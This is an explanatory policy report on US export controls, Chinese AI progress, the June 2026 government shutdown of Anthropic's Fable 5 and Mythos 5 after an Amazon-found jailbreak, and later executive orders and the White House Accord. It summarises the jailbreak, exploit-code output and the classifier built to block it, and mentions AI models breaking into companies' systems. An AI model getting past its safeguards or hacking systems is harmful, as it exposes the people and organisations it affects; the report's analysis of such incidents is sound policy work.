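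The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report in November that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities taken from American models. Thezvi thinks distillation from Claude was clearly part of Kimi K3's success but nowhere near all of it. His view fits the evidence better, because developers who use distillation still have to build a large and capable model first. But the trouble at Z.ai suggests that some developers depend heavily on distillation.

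Distillation is better suited to catching up than to overtaking, because a developer can't copy a model until someone else has built it and given customers access. Leading developers can also make their models harder to copy. Moonshot has started using models from Google and Meta because those from OpenAI and Anthropic had become more difficult to copy, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026), which summarises reporting by Reuters.

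Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a block on distillation to hurt Chinese laboratories sooner, but he expects losing rented chips to hurt their flagship models more. He told VOA, in *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), that distillation mainly helps with post-training, which refines a model for particular tasks, while rented chips matter most for pretraining, which builds its basic abilities.

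SemiAnalysis projects that post-training will take 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power by late 2026, up from about 5% in early 2024 (Qian, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). If Chinese developers follow the same path, a chip shortage will hurt them in post-training too.

A company can also settle for a smaller model. While its roughly 3-trillion-parameter GLM-5.5 was running late, Z.ai released the 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 and said it could match models three or four times larger. Smaller models are also cheaper to serve. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to run than a similarly capable American model on five of seven tests. But small models tend to hold less knowledge, as DeepSeek's engineers acknowledged about V3.2. Z.ai and Moonshot are also still planning large models, which they would have little reason to do if small ones could always match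 them.

### From fewer chips to a longer lag

The case that the controls slowed Chinese AI has three premises:

1. The controls left Chinese developers with less computing power than they would otherwise have had.
2. Developers with less computing power build weaker models, or build the same models later.
3. Nothing else that the controls set off made up for the loss.

If all three are true, the lag is longer than it would have been without the controls.

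There is good evidence that the controls have reduced Chinese companies' computing power in recent years. The companies applied for far more chips than BIS approved, and several went abroad to rent what they couldn't import. At the H100's launch price, the 3.4 million chips in the export applications would have cost about $115 billion. Companies sometimes ask for more than they intend to buy, but these plainly wanted far more than they got. Some of the shortfall in 2026 came from Beijing's own import limits rather than the US controls.

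The effect was much weaker at first because the A800 and H800 stayed legal to export until October 2023. Chips bought before a control takes effect also keep working for years, and new data centres take time to build. The models of 2024 and early 2025 are therefore weak evidence of how well the 2023 controls worked, and the effects of the November 2026 rule may not show before mid-2027.

Training compute and model capability are only loosely linked. DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 came out a month apart with nearly the same index score, although Grok 3 used almost 90 times the training compute. A skilled team can outperform a badly run project that has many more chips. Within one company, though, more chips allow bigger models and more experiments. American laboratories spend most of their money on computing, which they would be unlikely to do if it didn't help.

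A simple calculation gives an idea of how much a national shortage could matter. Suppose the leader's training compute grows fivefold a year, as it has since 2020, and better methods make each operation three times as useful each year. The leader's effective computing power then grows 15-fold a year. If a follower learns of the same methods at once but has only 1/k of the computing power,

lag in years = ln k ÷ ln 15

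Epoch AI's figures for each country's share of the world's AI computing power give a ratio k of about 7, which means a lag of 8.6 months. 80,000 Hours puts k at 16, which means a lag of about a year.

The estimated effect of the controls also depends heavily on what k, the ratio of US to Chinese computing power, would have been without them, which nobody can observe. Assuming the ratio is 7 today, if China would otherwise have had half as much computing power as the US, its lag would have been about three months, and the controls added five or six. If it would have had a fifth as much, its lag would have been seven months, and the controls added only a month and a half. Neither answer is a real estimate, because the calculation leaves out distillation and treats each country as one laboratory.

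Any new effort the controls prompted in China seems unlikely to fully offset their effect by 2026. The controls probably pushed some Chinese engineers to work harder on efficiency, but many of those engineers would have wanted cheaper models anyway, and American laboratories can adopt what they publish. The controls also encouraged the Chinese chip industry, which still makes far too few chips to replace those the controls block. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be critical for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

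### Other reasons for the lag

The main rival explanation is a lack of money. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. A start-up such as Moonshot might not have been able to afford an American-sized cluster even without the controls. Tencent's unspent budget suggests that money is not what limits Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

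Chinese laboratories also have fewer people. Qian notes that DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025, and that salaries at Chinese laboratories are about an eighth of those at American ones. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions in 2019, 87 still worked at one in 2025. The chip shortage may cause some of this talent gap, since researchers with few chips can test fewer of their ideas, so talent may not be a completely separate cause.

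Two other common explanations, shortages of electricity and data, are less convincing. China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, so a general lack of power isn't holding it back. Laboratories in both countries also train largely on the same internet data, although China's market for specialised post-training data is less developed.

The controls also can't explain the whole lag because American companies already led in 2023, when Chinese developers had barely begun to feel the shortage. Over the next three years, the lag rose and fell without a clear trend. That could mean the controls had little effect, or they stopped China from catching up.

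The controls may have their largest effect on how much AI Chinese companies can provide, rather than on how good their best model is. A company with few chips can pool them for one big training run, but it can't use them to serve hundreds of millions of people at the same time. Lin's complaint at Alibaba was about this conflict. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many a week. Language, politics and competition account for much of that difference. Still, a country can keep up on a leaderboard while its companies ration what they offer customers and researchers, and measuring the capability lag in months wouldn't show this rationing.

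### Does DeepSeek disprove the policy?

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled the best American models, and many people concluded that the chip controls had failed. DeepSeek claimed to have trained its model for about $6 million, roughly the cost of 2.8 million chip-hours at $2 each. That figure covers the final training run of V3, the model R1 is based on, and leaves out staff, failed experiments and the purchase of the chips.

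DeepSeek trained on H800s, which the first version of the controls allowed. Its success is therefore good evidence that this version had a large loophole, but much weaker evidence about later versions. It also doesn't show that DeepSeek had enough chips, since its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had named the chip ban as his main problem only months before.

DeepSeek disproves the stronger claim that controls would keep Chinese companies from building anything close to the best models. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence goes further, arguing that China's progress raises doubts about whether the restrictions are useful. That would follow if they were meant to stop Chinese AI altogether, but a strong Chinese model doesn't prove they have failed if the aim is a longer lead.

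China would probably be somewhat behind even without the controls, because its companies have smaller revenues and it started later, so its lag is not proof that the controls work.

No study so far identifies the causal effect of the controls on the capability of Chinese models. Jin and colleagues come closest, but they don't estimate an effect on capability.

The November 2026 rule on rented chips may allow a better test, because it affects some Chinese companies much more than others. Triolo says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on Nvidia chips abroad, while other developers train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese hardware. If Moonshot's releases slow down in 2027 and those of similar companies with chips in China don't, that would be fairly good evidence that the rule slowed Moonshot. But researchers would have to separate the rule's effect from that of American companies'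 safeguards against distillation, which were tightened in the same months and had Moonshot as one of their main targets.

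## What happened when export controls were applied to AI models?

The US government has twice tried to apply export law to AI models themselves instead of the chips that train and run them. In January 2025, it issued a general control on model weights but never enforced it. In June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to get licences for two finished models, and customers around the world lost access to both for more than two weeks.

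### The 2025 control on weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which also sorted countries into tiers for chip exports, would have required companies to get a licence before exporting the weights of any model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, unless the developer had published them. BIS planned to refuse most applications. It made an exception for companies based in the United States and 18 favoured countries, as long as they met security conditions and kept the weights out of Macau and the D:5 countries.

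BIS was strict because someone who steals a model's weights once can keep and copy them forever. It exempted published weights, judging that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, since nobody would have a reason to steal it.

The threshold used training compute as a stand-in for a model's abilities, so it could cover a weaker model and miss a stronger one. By Epoch AI's estimates, the control would have covered Grok 3 but not GPT-5, which came out six months later and was clearly better despite using less than a fifth as much training compute.

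The rule placed no new restrictions on people who use a model over the internet. Foreign employees of American and allied companies could have worked with controlled weights without a licence. The June 2026 order had neither exemption.

The Trump administration dropped the rule two days before most companies had to comply, so nobody had to apply for a licence to export weights.

### From release to shutdown and back

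Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

The trouble began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards (a "jailbreak"). *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) says that Amazon's chief executive told officials about the finding.

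On Friday 12 June, officials called Anthropic at 1 pm and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw the models, according to an Axios report relayed by Demir (2026). At 5:21 pm, the company received an is-informed letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The government had used the same instrument against Nvidia's H20. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or giving any foreign person access, wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night.

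More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government on 14 June to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department the next day, and talks continued for two weeks.

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. The exemption covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but did not mention Fable 5. Mythos 5 therefore came back first, although it had fewer safeguards. This makes some sense, because the government knew who would be using it. The exemption also meant that officials were deciding which companies could buy a commercial product. Ruwitch and Simon (2026), in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*, describe this as a new level of government influence over AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had no objection to extensive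 safety testing but didn't like "the government picking the customers".

Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public, worldwide | A few Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Approved US organisations |
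| From 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations, with talks on adding others |

### Why a rule about foreigners stopped the models for Americans

The US "deemed export" rule treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country. A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. For example, if someone gives controlled source code to an Indian colleague working in San Francisco on a temporary visa, the law counts that as an export to India.

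Lutnick's letter explicitly covered deemed exports, which include giving foreign nationals access inside the United States. Anthropic might have been able to block internet addresses outside the country, but an address wouldn't distinguish a French student in Boston from her American roommate. The order took effect at once, and according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a complete shutdown was the only way to be sure of complying.

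Selling only to American companies would not have solved the problem either, because each customer would have had to keep its foreign employees away from the model. That is probably why the exemption of 26 June mentioned those employees.

The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Rozenshtein (2026) warns in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried the government. He adds that American laboratories would find it hard to recruit abroad if the control lasted.

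### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick cited two legal powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown analyses on Mondaq. The first, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before. The second, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

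The military-intelligence provision fits the order badly. It deals with particular users in particular countries, but Lutnick restricted access for every foreign person in the world. He also didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models would make possible, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

A more basic objection is that customers of Fable 5 send questions over the internet and get answers back, but never receive the model itself. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. A deemed export also requires a "release" of technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone doesn't count as one. The House's vote for the Remote Access Security Act suggests that many lawmakers thought BIS did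 not yet have power over remote access.

The government could reply that distillation makes access close to a transfer, because a rival can train its own model on the answers. The Harvard essay compares this with software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct a finished program's source code, yet the deemed export rule excludes finished programs. The comparison isn't perfect, since Anthropic says companies distil its models on a large scale, but those companies get a different and usually weaker model, not Anthropic's weights.

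Rozenshtein, who calls the government's authority "plausible", suggests another argument. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might be controlled technology. That could justify restricting dangerous answers, but it would justify cutting off all foreign users only if Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block those answers. Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not name any controlled item that their answers might help produce.

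The government's case looks strongest for foreign employees who handle the weights directly and weakest for someone in Canada asking Fable 5 to edit a letter. Even the stronger part was new because, according to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

The government never published its evidence. Lutnick's letter mentioned only the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave a fuller account. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work, that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the order was a last resort. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*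 (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the problem.

Another reason may have been officials' fear that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report of this fear, but the report rests on a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the matter with the company.

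Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow. The researchers had essentially asked Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, which is routine work for people who defend computer systems. The company argued that recalling models for such findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It also said the US government and AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. A person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the launch.

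On 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. This detail was missing from its first statement and is closer to what Sacks described. But the company had given the same task to eight other models, and all of them could do it, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, blocking Fable 5 did not keep this capability from China, because a Chinese company already offered it. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but the government has not published anything that contradicts them.

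Most of the published commentary was critical. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes a security researcher who had seen the findings and called the order an "own goal" for national defence. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, objected that the government had used a tool meant for foreign adversaries on an American company whose model it had already reviewed. Supporters of AI oversight also objected. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that the order did not improve safety and bypassed the voluntary testing arrangement that the White House had chosen ten days earlier.

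Politics may have played a part. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the order. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber skills, which is hard to explain if those skills were the only concern.

In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis thinks the government may have had a legitimate security concern and rejects the idea that the order was a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. The government's intention matters less to the allied governments and businesses that depend on the models. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that they had no contractual remedy when they lost access, and that they should now treat access to American models as a privilege Washington can revoke within days.

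### What the order restricted

The order kept two finished models from customers for about 18 days, while Anthropic's other models stayed on sale. Lutnick did not limit the company's computing power, stop it from training new models or prevent its American staff from using the two withheld models.

The order may still have slowed research a little. Foreign researchers could not legally use Mythos 5 until 26 June or Fable 5 until 30 June, and companies increasingly use their best models to help build the next ones. Technical staff also spent two weeks talking with officials and working on new safeguards. But some chips that had been serving Fable 5 may have been free for other work, and nobody has shown that the order delayed a training run. By November, a later model in the same series, Fable 5.2, was one of the two leaders in Epoch AI's index. The order may have delayed it by a few days,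 but there is no way to tell.

When customers regained access, Anthropic had also added a newly trained classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says it blocks the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases. The classifier also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and those requests go to the older Opus 4.8 instead.

### The price of getting the models back

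Lutnick listed what Anthropic had agreed to when he withdrew the order, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. The company would look for security risks and fix them, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with officials on standards and releases, including those of future models. Anthropic's own account has four commitments:

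- give government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards
- investigate serious jailbreaks quickly and report them to the government
- set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing
- help develop a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry

Giving the government early access to models could delay releases if testing takes a long time, but Anthropic didn't promise to wait for approval. It also promised staff and computing power for government testing and joint research, which it will have to divert from other work, but it didn't say how much. Anthropic had already been working with government testers for nearly two years, so some of its commitments formalised existing practice.

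Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score jailbreaks on how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort they take to use and how easy they are to find. If weaker models really could do everything in Amazon's report, that jailbreak would score very low on the first measure. Such a scale might have prevented the shutdown if the government had accepted Anthropic's tests.

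No court has ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, a US company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). The company argued that Commerce had exceeded its legal authority. It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from its law firm, Spencer Fane.

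The government therefore still claims the power, and companies don't know what would trigger it. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical thresholds for the models that concern it, using a category of the control list meant for new technologies. No second letter of this kind about a model seems to have become public. The government may not need one if companies cooperate when asked. In late June, OpenAI agreed to the government's request to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

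## What have US executive orders required of AI developers?

Only one US executive order has placed a general legal duty on frontier developers. Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required them to report their largest training runs to the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. His June 2026 order invites developers to show the government their most capable models before release but doesn't require them to. Even so, OpenAI delayed the public launch of GPT-5.6 for 13 days that summer because the government asked it to.

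### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can set deadlines and tell agencies how to use the powers and money they already have. To impose a new duty on a private company, the president needs authority from a statute or the Constitution. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no such authority when he ordered the seizure of the country's steel mills.

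An order can still affect companies indirectly. An agency may use an existing statute to demand something of them, or the government may set conditions for the products it buys. Officials may also make a request, and a company may agree because it fears what they could do if it refuses.

Orders are also easy to undo. A president can revoke one with a signature, and Order 14110 ended in a day. An agency usually has to repeal a regulation formally, so the chip rule of January 2025 remained legally in place for 18 months after BIS announced it would not enforce it.

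### Order 14110: reports on large training runs

The statute behind the reporting duty was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government collect information from industry for national defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses can face a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. In the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), Biden told the Commerce Department to use the act to make developers report:

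- any current or planned training of a powerful model, and how they protected it against intruders
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected those
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous abilities, and what the company had done about them

The reporting duty applied to "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping amateurs make biological weapons or by evading human control. Until the Commerce Department wrote a technical definition, the department was to require reports on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ operations.

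Owners of large computing clusters also had to report them, starting at a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations a second. That is about 100,000 H100s, or half as many if one counts 8-bit operations instead of 16-bit ones. The two thresholds fit together fairly well. If a cluster of that size achieved 30% of its peak, it would reach 10²⁶ operations in

10²⁶ ÷ (0.3 × 10²⁰) ≈ 3.3 million seconds, or about 39 days

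In January 2024, the Biden administration announced that Commerce had begun requiring the reports. The administration did not publish them, so outsiders don't know which companies reported or what they disclosed. In September 2024, BIS proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reports and estimated that no more than 15 companies would exceed its thresholds. BIS had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order.

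No model released while the order was in force is publicly estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ operations in training. Epoch AI's highest estimate for a model released before the order was revoked is about half that. But companies also had to report training in progress. xAI released Grok 3, which Epoch AI estimates used well over 10²⁶ operations, four weeks after the revocation. Elon Musk had said in early January that the model's pretraining was complete, so xAI should have reported it while the order still applied.

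The order required developers to provide information but did not require them to get permission. A company could report that its model might help someone build a biological weapon and legally continue training it. The main burden was paperwork, and no public evidence shows that the order delayed a training run or a release. The reports could have given officials early warning of a dangerous model, but nobody outside government can tell whether they did.

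Biden also told Commerce to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report any foreigner who rented their computers for a very large training run. Commerce proposed the rule in January 2024 but had not finalized it a year later. The rule would have provided some of the customer information that BIS lacked in 2026, but it would not have covered data centres that foreign companies ran without an American cloud provider.

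The revocation ended the reporting duty for developers and cluster owners. The government's AI testing body was renamed CAISI and continued to test models by agreement with their developers.

### The 2025 orders

Three days after revoking Order 14110, Trump signed "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". It required agencies to review all their actions under Biden's order and undo any that hindered American dominance in AI. Three more orders followed in July 2025. One sped up permits for data centres, and another promoted exports of American AI. The third required agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truthfulness and "ideological neutrality", which affected developers only if they wanted to sell to the government.

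In December 2025, Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, since a president can't repeal them himself. He also told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. Developers still had to obey state AI laws unless Congress or a court intervened.

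None of these orders restricted training or release, and several were meant to speed up AI development.

### How 90 days became 30

The administration changed course after Anthropic previewed Mythos in April 2026 and the model found thousands of unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that spring on a possible order, and an early draft would have made government review mandatory. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let CAISI test their models before release.

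By late May, the White House had a voluntary version of the order ready and invited AI executives to a signing ceremony. The order would have let developers give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before releasing it to other partners. Lennett (2026) recounts in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks lobbied against the draft overnight and the White House abruptly cancelled the ceremony. Trump said he didn't want a "blocker" to get in the way of the American lead over China.

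On 2 June, he signed a nearly identical order that cut the 90 days to 30. Sacks called the change "a game changer", according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). Sacks argued that laboratories could now comply without delaying a release, because the review could run alongside their other preparations.

### The order of 2 June 2026

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Order 14409) gives most of its firm instructions to agencies. They had 30 days to strengthen their cyber defences and set up a clearinghouse where government and industry could coordinate the search for software flaws. The attorney general was to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

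Section 3 deals with frontier models and gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with four parts:

1. Agencies build a classified benchmark, a set of tests of what models can do in cyberattack and defence.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
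4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

Order 14110 and the 2025 control on weights both used training compute as a trigger, while this order uses a model's measured abilities. Abilities are a better guide to danger, but the benchmark covers only cyber skills, so a model that could help design a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The threshold is also secret, so a developer may not know whether its model will qualify until the developer asks.

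The 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, not its release to the public. If a developer plans to give its partners a model on 1 September, the government could have access from 2 August. The order does not limit how long the partners can then have the model before the public does. Sacks's argument that the order need not delay releases covers only the 30 days before the partners get the model.

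### The unpublished framework

According to a White House official in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Accounts differ on how much the industry knew by then. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but people familiar with the plans told Semafor that the companies had not yet seen the details (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*).

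On 4 August, officials presented the framework to leading companies at the White House. The companies present agreed to it, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). The White House did not plan to publish the framework, and it was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News released *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

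Outsiders know about the framework mostly from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a covered model is one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art capabilities" or "national security risks". It excludes open models, including the Chinese ones that most worry Washington. That exclusion makes practical sense for models already published, but it also applies to an American company about to publish the weights of a dangerous model.

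Axios reports that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30-day review, and that the models would be kept in secure environments with detailed logs of who uses them. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the company's own staff. If she is right, this part of the scheme is the most likely to slow research, because a laboratory would lose much of the use of its best model for up to a month while it worked on the next one. But the restriction may apply only to the copy the government is testing. The order calls for protection against insider risk while the government has access, which fits this narrower reading better.

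Officials also asked companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. This weakens Sacks's argument about delay, because a company with a nearly ready model has few other preparations left to make during the review. To avoid waiting, it would have to finish its own work early or launch before the 30 days were up, which the order allows because 30 days is the maximum.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the arrangement because the NSA both helps set the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with no outside experts to catch errors. It proposes having the assessments checked by government-funded research centres, which don't take developers' money. It also calls for published criteria for trusted partners, since a hospital network or a foreign government can't otherwise tell whether it could qualify.

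It is not publicly clear which models, if any, have gone through the full 30-day process since August.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

GPT-5.6 came out before the framework existed. According to a report by The Information, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff on 24 June that the government had asked for a limited release and would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". He hoped for a broader release a couple of weeks later.

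Two days later, OpenAI opened a preview to a small group of partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* confirms that the company limited the release at the government's request and had told officials who was taking part. The public got access on Thursday 9 July, after the administration had "approved" it, according to Quartz (2026). The June order does not give the government the power to approve releases.

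The request therefore delayed the public launch by at most 13 days, and perhaps by less, because OpenAI had its own reasons for caution. The Telegraph India's *Sol searching* reports that the company justified a phased rollout partly on the grounds that its tests can't cover every way people might use a model. But OpenAI also said that government control over access should not become normal practice, and Altman told staff that it was not the company's preferred long-term approach. OpenAI would probably have launched more widely on 26 June if officials had not objected.

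OpenAI held back all three GPT-5.6 models, including Terra, which was about as good as the existing GPT-5.5 and cost half as much. OpenAI claimed cyber gains for all three, but Sacks had said the scheme was meant only for a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities". OpenAI had judged that even Sol, the most capable of the three, fell short of its own "critical" cyber level.

The delay affected customers and revenue, but there is no evidence that it slowed OpenAI's research. The request concerned outside access, and OpenAI kept its model and chips.

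### How voluntary is the scheme?

The June order does not penalise developers that stay out. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This only prevents agencies from using section 3 as the legal basis for a licence, so National Law Review overstates the clause when it calls it an "explicit prohibition" on mandatory licensing. Section 5 leaves agencies' other legal powers intact, and ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export law powers to shut down Anthropic's two best models.

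Those models were still unavailable when OpenAI agreed to the limited preview of GPT-5.6. According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI had already shared its plans with senior officials when Howard Lutnick, who had signed the order against Anthropic, called Altman and warned him not to go ahead without approval from more agencies. OpenAI could legally refuse a request, but it had a choice only in a narrow sense, because it had just seen from the order against Anthropic what might follow a refusal.

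*White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, an early legal analysis on Mondaq, finds that the order does not make approval mandatory but seems intended to achieve something similar through voluntary participation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who opposes heavy regulation, later called the framework a "de facto licensing regime". Senator Bernie Sanders, by contrast, thought the order was voluntary and did almost nothing to protect Americans.

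Both criticisms can be partly right. Worried officials can put heavy pressure on a company, but without that pressure it has no fixed duty to test anything. The pressure also depends on who holds office and which companies they dislike. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that influence over the choice of partners could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic.

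An informal scheme also gives a company little protection if the government misuses it. The June order states that it creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue for breach of the order if officials kept its model for 45 days or rejected a partner without giving a reason. The developer could more easily challenge a formal licence decision, because a court could test it against a statute.

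The GPT-5.6 case doesn't show how often this will happen. It took place at an unusually tense moment, before the agencies' benchmark was due, and companies may push back harder if a shutdown is less likely.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, after a summer in which AI models had broken into several companies' systems, Trump and executives of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out four layers of control that each company promised to adopt:

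- controls that monitor models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and that stop them from hacking or gaining access they should not have
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems
- an independent outside auditor that assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives reports from the team and the auditor

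The Accord is broader than the June order because it covers training as well as release, but it has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), and the text says only that turning the promises into law may make sense "over time". Many large developers already had internal safety teams, so the outside audits are probably the most significant addition.

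Crowell & Moring says the auditors assess whether a company's controls are operating properly. A company with weak controls could therefore pass if they worked as designed. None of the four layers, as the firm describes them, requires a company to stop training or postpone a release after a bad result. It is unclear whether any outside auditor has yet examined one of the six companies under the Accord.

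The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could expose them to antitrust claims. Private plaintiffs have already sued AI companies, accusing them of coordinating to "pace" development. A voluntary accord can't exempt safety cooperation from antitrust law, though Congress could. The legal risk may discourage the companies from agreeing to anything that would significantly slow them down.

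*Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order Trump signed the same day, mainly directs agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and senior officials from the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), the force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do about them. It will also look at how companies report hacks and other incidents involving AI, and how the government could respond better with its existing powers.

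The report is due around 1 February 2027 and seems not to have been published as of early December 2026. The Force's announced job is to coordinate and advise, so any new duty for developers would have to come from Congress or an agency with legal authority. Clayton has given little reason to expect proposals for a slowdown. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" and argued that the US could deal with AI's dangers better if it stayed ahead.

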